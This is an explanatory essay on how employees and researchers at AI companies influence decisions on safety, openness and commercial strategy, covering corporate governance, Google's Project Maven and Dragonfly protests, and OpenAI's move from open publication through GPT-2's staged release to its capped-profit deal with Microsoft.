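# How employees and researchers influence AI companies' decisions on safety, openness and commercial strategy

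## What staff can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Researchers and engineers at AI companies often hold strong views about what the technology is for. Since 2018 they have repeatedly challenged their employers over military contracts, the release of research and models, safety, and ways of making money. Some signed letters or refused work, while others resigned, testified, or left to found competitors. Staff have also pushed for faster growth, since many of them own part of the company. These disputes matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It is hard to tell whether staff pressure changes what these companies do, because a company usually has several reasons for changing a decision and seldom publishes all of them.

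### Who formally decides

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys how each group can influence AI. Managers write policies, set up review bodies, and shape hiring and pay. Shareholders can vote on resolutions, sell their shares, sue, or replace directors, but these powers are limited in practice. Resolutions generally do not bind management. Fights over board seats are expensive, and the 205 campaigns that activist investors launched in 2019 won only 76 seats. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Facebook, now Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them.

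An employee's job normally carries no vote on directors, contracts or product launches. Employees who own voting shares can use them like any other small shareholder.

Some AI developers have added another governing body. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later put its commercial business under a nonprofit board. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of those directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, the board had seven seats in early October 2026. The trust was responsible for filling four, one of which was vacant, while common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one.

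Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing added a special share for the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the directors whom the trust does not pick. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic describes the trustees' job as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so a researcher who objects to a launch still has to persuade executives.

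Anthropic's filing contains an exception to the rule that staff hold no vote. According to Popular AI, a separate class of employee shares carries votes on certain specified protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is real formal power, but far less than a vote on whether to release a model. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Corporate governance for ethical AI development*, wants staff to have much more power. She calls workers "labor investors" and argues that AI staff need a voice in corporate decisions as well as legal protection for those who report wrongdoing.

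### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, quietly or with a public explanation. Voice means trying to change the organisation from inside, by argument, petition, refusal or formal complaint. Resignations and complaints both show managers that something is wrong, but a complaint can also identify the problem.

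Hirschman expected people to put less effort into complaining where leaving is easy. In his example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, so the school loses the people best able to point out its faults. Loyalty counters this by making members more likely to stay and press for improvement. The trade-off has exceptions. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Employment also differs from the consumer markets that Hirschman's model fits best, because managers have authority over the people who complain. They may treat a complaint as disloyalty, so a loyal employee may keep quiet.

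Employees at an AI company usually start by arguing their case in a project meeting or in comments on a design document. They can also shape the technology directly. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that managers leave many details of design and implementation to the people doing the work, and that researchers in fundamental research groups often have wide latitude over what they study. When argument fails, employees can gather signatures, which shows management how many people object and helps the objectors find one another. They can also refuse an assignment, which is most effective when few colleagues could take it over. By forming a union, they can move from occasional pressure to bargaining through a permanent organisation.

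Other methods bring in outsiders. An employee may leak a plan to a journalist, or become a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, an internal channel or the public. An insider can also testify to a legislature or court, which can compel the company to answer. Leaks and petitions often work together. Cihon and colleagues described a pattern in which a worker leaks a controversial project, press coverage makes it safer for colleagues to speak because none of them has to break the story, and an open letter then turns general unease into a specific demand.

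Resignation is exit, but it also serves partly as voice when the person publishes an explanation. So does a credible threat by many people to leave together. People who leave can also found a rival company, which competes with their old employer for customers and staff, and can try to show that a business run on different principles is viable.

Cihon and colleagues suggested that actions which demand more commitment and carry more risk of reprisal tend to have more effect, but their own cases include failures. In 2018, Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company to abandon its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft kept the bid, and its president restated company policy on military work. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter, backed by a shareholder resolution, against the use of the company's AI in oil extraction, but Amazon did not stop.

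### Why AI researchers may have unusual bargaining power

Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, asked why AI staff had won anything. He used a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a party is strong if a breakdown in talks would hurt its opponent badly and itself only a little. He examined five conditions that affect bargaining power and judged that four favoured AI workers.

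- Their employers' products need constant upkeep, and many of these companies sell to the public. Google has more to fear from consumer opinion than Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients.
- The work needs highly skilled people, and a company cannot carry on with a skeleton crew.
- Demand for specialists exceeded supply. In 2018 people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.
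- AI workers seemed fairly committed to acting together. They attended the same conferences, published on the same open sites and shared norms of professional responsibility.

The structure of bargaining was the one condition that worked against staff. Few belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say publicly, even after they left.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, since there were too few of them to meet demand.

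Belfield gives reasons why this might not last. Universities were training more specialists, and estimates of how many already existed ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, depending on who counted as a specialist. If companies moved from research towards routine implementation, they could hire people with more common skills. A larger workforce that had not built its careers around the same small conferences might also agree on less. His evidence stops in 2019, and his best corporate example comes from a single company, Google, which decided to leave the military drone-video programme Project Maven after staff protests.

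Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a later essay, makes a bolder claim for staff power. Its author, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that talent is even scarcer at the frontier than elsewhere in technology. An accomplished technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers received pay packages of $5 million or more a year. Rivals are ready to hire such people, so they can quit without leaving the field. The author reports that executives at the laboratories privately agree about their employees' power, but this is hard to check, and some people who read drafts disagreed with parts of the argument.

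The essay also acknowledges that no employee may be able to stop a release alone. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and company leaders control those budgets. Researchers who resign keep their skills but lose access to the company's computers, and others fill their jobs, often with similar ideas. The essay proposes that staff use their bargaining power while their skills are scarce to press for an elected representative on the board or for something like the works councils of other countries, through which employees formally advise executives.

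Pay complicates staff influence more than either author allows. AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, often as unvested equity, which employees don't yet own and lose if they leave early. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reconsideration of Hirschman's theory, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. A researcher with a large unvested grant is in that middle position, free to leave but only by giving up a lot of money. Equity may also change what staff want. The Brookings author assumes that staff care less than leaders about the value of the stock, which is plausible for a junior engineer but much less so for an early employee whose holdings are worth millions.

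### Five questions about influence

Bargaining power is only a capacity. To judge whether staff actually changed a decision, it helps to put the same five questions to every case. Together they form a test of influence:

1. Did staff state the demand before the company decided?
2. Did the decision move towards the demand?
3. Does a document or testimony name staff pressure as a reason?
4. What other pressures acted at the same time?
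5. Did the change last?

Timing is mostly useful for ruling out influence. A letter that arrives after a decision cannot have caused it, unless managers expected the letter. Anyone judging influence also needs to compare the direction of the decision with what staff requested, because a company can announce a concession on a related issue and leave the disputed project unchanged.

Written reasons and testimony are the most useful evidence, but their quality varies. Organisers have an interest in claiming victories. Executives may prefer to deny that a petition influenced them, since admitting it encourages more petitions, although sometimes they benefit from appearing to listen. Testimony under oath and emails and board minutes from the time of the decision deserve more weight than press statements.

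Other pressures can fully explain an apparent success by staff. In 2018 hundreds of Amazon employees demanded that the company stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and management refused. Amazon halted the sales in 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd had set off mass protests and IBM had just announced its own withdrawal. Microsoft followed, and its president acknowledged the steps IBM and Amazon had taken. Cihon and colleagues say that nonprofits, the public, governments and management prompted these decisions, and do not list workers.

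AI companies are under financial pressure almost all the time. The Irish Times, in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), expected Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Commercial needs can conflict with a staff demand or happen to align with it. They can also lead a company to restore an old policy once attention has moved on, which is why the test includes how long a change lasts.

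An invented case shows how the answers combine. Larkfield, a company of 900 people, plans to release a voice-copying tool in May. In March, 210 employees sign a letter asking for a delay until the tool can check that the speaker has consented. In April, the company moves the release to September, saying it needs more testing. The same month, a regulator opens an inquiry into a competitor's product. Larkfield releases the tool in September with consent checks, then removes them for business customers the following spring.

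The postponement came after the letter and gave the signers what they had requested. Staff influence could explain it, but so could concerns in the legal department. If a lawsuit revealed an April email in which the head of product warned the chief executive that the speech team would not finish the release version without the checks, staff pressure would become a probable cause. The regulator's inquiry may also have given the chief executive a good reason to wait, and the email would not establish that either reason was enough on its own. Staff probably helped to win a four-month delay and a safeguard, but the achievement was smaller because the company later removed the checks for some users. If Larkfield's board had already agreed in February to postpone, the letter would not explain the delay at all.

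### What the record leaves out

A tally of known cases will mislead in two ways. Writers retell dramatic disputes and company reversals more readily than they mention letters that management ignored, so a list drawn from memory makes open letters look more effective than they are. But employees often go public only after private argument has failed, so the list also overrepresents hard disputes and tends to miss those in which managers gave way early.

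Quiet persuasion leaves little or no record. Cihon et al. observed that small acts, such as raising an ethical concern in a project meeting, are rarely well documented, though colleagues at AI companies told them such acts are common. This testimony is second-hand and doesn't show how often the concerns changed anything. Managers may also drop an idea because they expect staff to object. Staff have then shaped the result without stating a demand, so the test of influence doesn't detect it. Surveys and interviews can uncover some of this influence, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to report.

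## Google staff protests, 2018 to 2019

The dispute over Project Maven is better documented than most disputes of this kind. Reporters obtained internal emails, attendees described staff meetings to the press, and Google published its own account of its decision. This makes it the best early case for applying the test of influence.

### A contract most staff had not heard of

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. It wanted software that could identify vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories and help track individuals as they came and went, according to Conger and Cameron in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. It worked through an intermediary, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

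In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put Google's share of Maven at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the larger figure as a forecast of Google's revenue, although Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. Executives also linked Maven to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

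They worried about publicity from the start. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media". Black replied that the news would come out anyway and that Google should announce it on its own terms, but the company kept quiet.

Most employees outside the cloud division learned of Maven in late February 2018, when information about it reached an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron published the story in March. Google responded that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the system flagged images for human review, and that the work was "non-offensive".

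Meanwhile, some engineers in the cloud division had refused an assignment from their managers to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates one customer's data on separate hardware and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes how the engineers, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, took their case to Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive. One person familiar with the episode said Hölzle postponed the feature, and another said the engineers got it scaled back. The air gap was not hard to build and Google could easily have found other people to do it, so the engineers' success did not depend on rare skills. Current and former employees said the refusal helped set off the larger protests.

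### The letter and the resignations

In their protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire, 2018). They appealed to Google's reputation as well as to its moral responsibility.

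*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April. A company spokesman said that most of them had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project. The letter continued to gain signatures after Google explained further, reaching nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff, by the beginning of June.

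Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended the contract, but at a meeting in April she reportedly told employees she was sorry Google had signed it without ethical guidelines in place, and promised to take on no more such work until it had them, according to Fortune (2018). Google also held a debate on the subject three times in one day so that offices around the world could watch. Greene maintained that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at Google and a leader of the protest, countered that offensive uses would be hard to separate from other uses, according to Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018).

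About a dozen employees resigned in the spring, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Gizmodo (2018) reported that some objected to any military work, while others thought executives had stopped listening. Several wrote explanations that colleagues collected in an internal document, so by resigning they also made their objections known inside the company. In mid-May, Google was still defending the contract.

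### What Google decided, and what it kept doing

On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek a follow-on contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). People with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not promised to stay out of other military AI work.

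Six days later Google published its AI Principles. They named four kinds of AI that the company would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

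This was much narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google could have argued that Maven complied, since the principal purpose of software that labels objects for a human analyst is not to injure people. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Bergen wrote in Bloomberg that this gave the cloud business a chance at lucrative government deals.

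Google continued the Maven work until the contract ran out. In early 2019 its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

Google's staff changed which companies worked on Maven, but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the work done. It is not entirely clear which companies did what after Google left because, as Lawfare notes, the Pentagon classifies Maven's budget and the programme has long been exempt from public-records requests. In December 2019, The Next Web relayed a report that Palantir was working on it. Palantir later held a $91.2 million Maven contract that began in September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir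 as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon as companies that stepped in, although the 2017 emails show that Amazon's cloud was already handling some Maven work.

### Did staff pressure end the contract?

The order of events fits. Staff made their demands about two months before Greene's announcement, while executives were still defending the deal.

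Google met the staff's demands only in part. It refused to cancel the contract, and Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". It agreed to let the contract end without renewal and adopted a written policy that still allowed most military work.

The most direct evidence of why Google decided not to renew the Maven contract comes from the meeting on 1 June. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company (quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). This account is second-hand, but it comes from several people within hours of the meeting. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) also said that Google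 hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff.

Greene gave a different explanation publicly, writing that Google had seen the need for a set of principles when it first considered the contract. If so, Google signed the contract without them, which is what she had reportedly apologised for in April. On 8 June she also admitted in an email to employees that the $9 million figure she had given them for the contract was wrong. She said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". She also acknowledged in the email that a "trust issue" had developed.

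"Backlash" could mean bad press or staff anger, and the two are hard to separate. Li had feared bad press months before any employee objected. Outsiders also joined the protest. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, ran its own petition, and academics published a letter supporting the Google employees, which Casilli (2018) describes signing in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its*. But much of the coverage depended on employees who leaked documents and described meetings, and without their revolt reporters would have had much less to report. Money cannot explain the decision, since Google expected the work to grow and help it win larger contracts.

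Executives do not seem to have simply changed their minds. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that activists had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" and that management was not fully behind the activists' agenda (Carpenter, 2021, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*). Brown had a motive to say this because he wanted Google back as a supplier, but his account is consistent with Greene's months of defending the deal.

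Google never resumed its Maven contract, but its broader retreat from military work was temporary. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, and Carpenter credits staff with that too. The evidence for their influence is weaker in this case, because Google cited its lack of some government certifications as well as its principles, and Amazon and Microsoft already had security authorisations that it lacked. By 2021 Google was pursuing Pentagon cloud work again. It withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and agreed to a classified Pentagon contract in 2026.

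Staff pressure was very probably a main cause of Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. It also seems to have sped up the AI Principles, though executives wrote them to suit a business that still wanted military customers.

### Dragonfly and the ethics council

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, the press revealed that Google was building Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would censor results to satisfy the government. About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month, mainly asking for a say in ethical reviews and enough information to judge what they were working on. Belfield records that two employees who circulated the letter called fighting one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, another group of employees published a letter under their own names demanding that Google cancel the project. Some people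 resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson, who later tracked Palantir's Maven contract.

Pichai told a House committee in December that Google had no plans to launch search in China "right now". In July 2019 another Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

Staff demands came first here too, and Google eventually did what the November signers wanted. But the case for staff influence is weaker than with Maven, because many others also opposed Dragonfly. Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end it, human rights groups campaigned against it, and members of both parties questioned Pichai about it. Press accounts also said that Google's privacy staff objected to how the Dragonfly team was using data on Chinese searches, and that the team lost access to that data. If those accounts are right, privacy staff using their ordinary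 authority may have done more to stall the project than the letters did.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight outsiders who would advise it on applying its AI Principles. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April employees published a petition asking Google to remove her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 of them signed it. Google dissolved the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

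Staff pressure was most likely the main cause, since the decision came only three days after the petition, although one member had already withdrawn and outside critics were pressing others to do the same. The signers had asked for a different membership, but Google dissolved the body instead. This removed the person staff objected to, but it also ended an outside check on Google's use of AI, though a weak one with no power to block anything.

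### Protests that did not end contracts

Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* noted at the time that employees at other companies were raising similar questions. In June 2018, during the public outcry over the separation of migrant families at the US border, more than 650 Salesforce employees asked their chief executive, Marc Benioff, to re-examine the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection. Benioff kept the contract and said the agency was not using Salesforce's products to separate families. The company then created an office for the ethical use of its technology. The Amazon protest over facial recognition, also in June 2018, failed too.

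Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to $480 million in November 2018 to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. In February 2019 employees demanded that the company cancel it, because they had not agreed to develop weapons. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. Two years later the Army awarded Microsoft a production contract worth up to about $22 billion.

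| Protest | Staff who signed | Commercial stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, Google | More than 4,000 | $15 million, with hopes of much more | Google let the contract expire |
| Dragonfly, Google | About 1,400 on the August letter | A return to search in China | Google ended the project |
| Ethics council, Google | More than 2,000 | No direct revenue | Google dissolved the council |
| HoloLens, Microsoft | A few hundred at most | Up to $480 million | Microsoft kept the contract |
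| Facial recognition, Amazon | Hundreds | Undisclosed | Amazon kept selling until 2020 |
| Border agency, Salesforce | More than 650 | Undisclosed | Salesforce kept the contract |

Google's petitions were the largest, but size does not fully explain the differences between the cases. The Salesforce signers were about 2% of some 30,000 employees, roughly the same share as signed the petition against Google's ethics council. Press coverage does not explain the differences well either, since journalists covered all six cases widely.

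How much a company would lose by giving way seems to matter more. Google could let its Maven contract expire without breaking it or abandoning its plans for government business, whereas Microsoft would have had to cancel a much larger deal three months after winning it. Salesforce fits this explanation less well, because it kept a border agency as a customer even though it took in more than $10 billion a year and could probably have afforded to lose the contract.

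Leaders' own views may explain some of the rest. Nadella defended military work on principle, and Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Executives find it hard to retreat from positions like these. Google's leaders were less certain. Li had worried about the company's image from the beginning, and Hölzle had reportedly sided with engineers who threatened to resign in 2013 over allegations that Google had helped with government surveillance. Greene had also weakened her case by giving staff the wrong price for a contract that most of them had only just discovered.

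### What happened to the organisers

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their legal claims out of court. Two of the organisers, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said the following April that managers had retaliated against them. Whittaker said she had been told to give up her outside work on AI ethics, and Stapleton said her manager had threatened to demote her. Google denied retaliating, and both women left the company within months.

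In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, some of them against possible work for the border agency. Google said the four had broken its data-security rules, while the employees said the company was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and firing workers.

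Google also made it harder for employees to find one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Most of the staff had first heard of Maven through mailing lists.

Some employees joined a permanent organisation, the Alphabet Workers Union. By November 2021 it had about 800 members, and it promised to fight Google's return to Pentagon cloud contracts. Google went ahead and won a share of a $9 billion deal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

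## Publication and outside money at OpenAI and Google, 2015 to 2021

While Google's staff were protesting over military customers, people at OpenAI were deciding how much of their research to publish and how to fund it. Staff and management are harder to separate in OpenAI's disputes, because some of the researchers who argued were also founders or senior managers. The two sides are easy to tell apart in Google's own dispute over publication in 2020.

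### From open publication to the Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI said it could put the public first because it was free from investors.

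OpenAI's founders had already thought about limits on openness. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the launch announcement as saying that AI should be spread as broadly "as is possible safely", although the copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Three weeks before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk proposing bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

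The best-known email in the collection, dated 2 January 2016, is from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Musk had forwarded him a message from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI might make it more dangerous. Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly race ahead. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

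Sutskever, a leading researcher, proposed the retreat from openness in his email within a month of OpenAI's launch, and the people in charge agreed. The email also suggests that researchers had some power over publication before anyone complained, because OpenAI expected to attract them by letting them publish. OpenAI (2024) released the email to rebut Musk's claim that it had betrayed its mission, and the passage it quoted in the body of its post stops just before the words about recruitment.

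OpenAI made the expectation public in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of its principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

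OpenAI said that many people inside and outside the organisation had given feedback on the Charter. One of them was Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who worked on safety. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, his private notes show that he argued for the promise to assist a rival. This is one participant's account, but it makes it plausible that staff influenced the Charter's most unusual clause.

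The emails also include a more ordinary case of staff objecting to a plan. In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of cryptocurrency to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns", and that he would consult all the staff because he needed their support. Ten days later Musk, a board member and major donor, refused to back the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. By March Altman had dropped it. The safety team got the result it wanted, but staff pressure was at most a contributing cause, because Musk's refusal could have been enough and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the leaders were already moving the same way.

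### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's expectation with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, showed that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said it would withhold the model, the training code and the dataset because people might use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It did release a technical paper and a much smaller model.

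In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and watching for misuse after each one.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model released |
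|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

From May, selected partners in AI and security research also had access to the two largest models. In August OpenAI said that malicious use or a partner's findings could still change its plans for the full version.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size, but only to 6.91 for the largest, so OpenAI judged that the final step added little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda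 for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. Caution may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so by November withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little.

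Researchers disagreed from the start. Some called the decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction. He presented the case for release but did not claim to know the right answer, and he noted that OpenAI was not confident about the danger either. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop did not account for how easily GPT-2 could produce fakes and how much people now relied on social media for the truth. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive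 systems so that society can adjust to each.

Staff seem to have designed this restriction themselves. The February announcement was written by seven researchers and policy specialists, including Sutskever, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Jack Clark, who ran policy. Brockman is credited only with commenting on drafts. Bylines are weak evidence of who had the idea, but nothing suggests that executives forced secrecy on the authors. Three of the seven later helped to found Anthropic.

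### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's money

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AGI would require billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, far below the $1 billion it had announced. The founders began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. He wanted to hold most of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive.

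In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the arrangement under negotiation could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk had assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Although few people in AI had more bargaining power, they doubted that a threat to quit would keep its force, because a company on track to build AGI would be "much more important than any individual". They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they thought their equity was good enough. Musk ended the talks within minutes and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman complained that the pair had told the whole team too much about the negotiations, which he thought distracted people from their work.

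OpenAI adopted a different structure in March 2019 when it created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps separately, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

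The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Weiss (2026) counts the caps on returns and the nonprofit's control among the features that set OpenAI apart from ordinary startups in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. The arrangement also gave staff something like startup shares, which OpenAI needed to compete for talent. Every employee agreed in writing that the Charter took priority over their returns, but they now had a personal interest in commercial success.

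OpenAI said that its daily work would not change and that it was developing technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only after building safe AGI. The draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier left room for licensing revenue in the meantime, but the published version omitted those words. In the email containing the draft, Altman also told Musk that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

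In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology developed on the way to AGI. In OpenAI's announcement (2019), Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. Fortune (2019) reported that the companies did not disclose the exact terms and that the arrangement puzzled some observers.

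Amodei had tried to shape those terms. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The Charter's promise to assist a rival was at the top, and Altman agreed to protect that promise. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. In the New Yorker's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman said he did not remember this. Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

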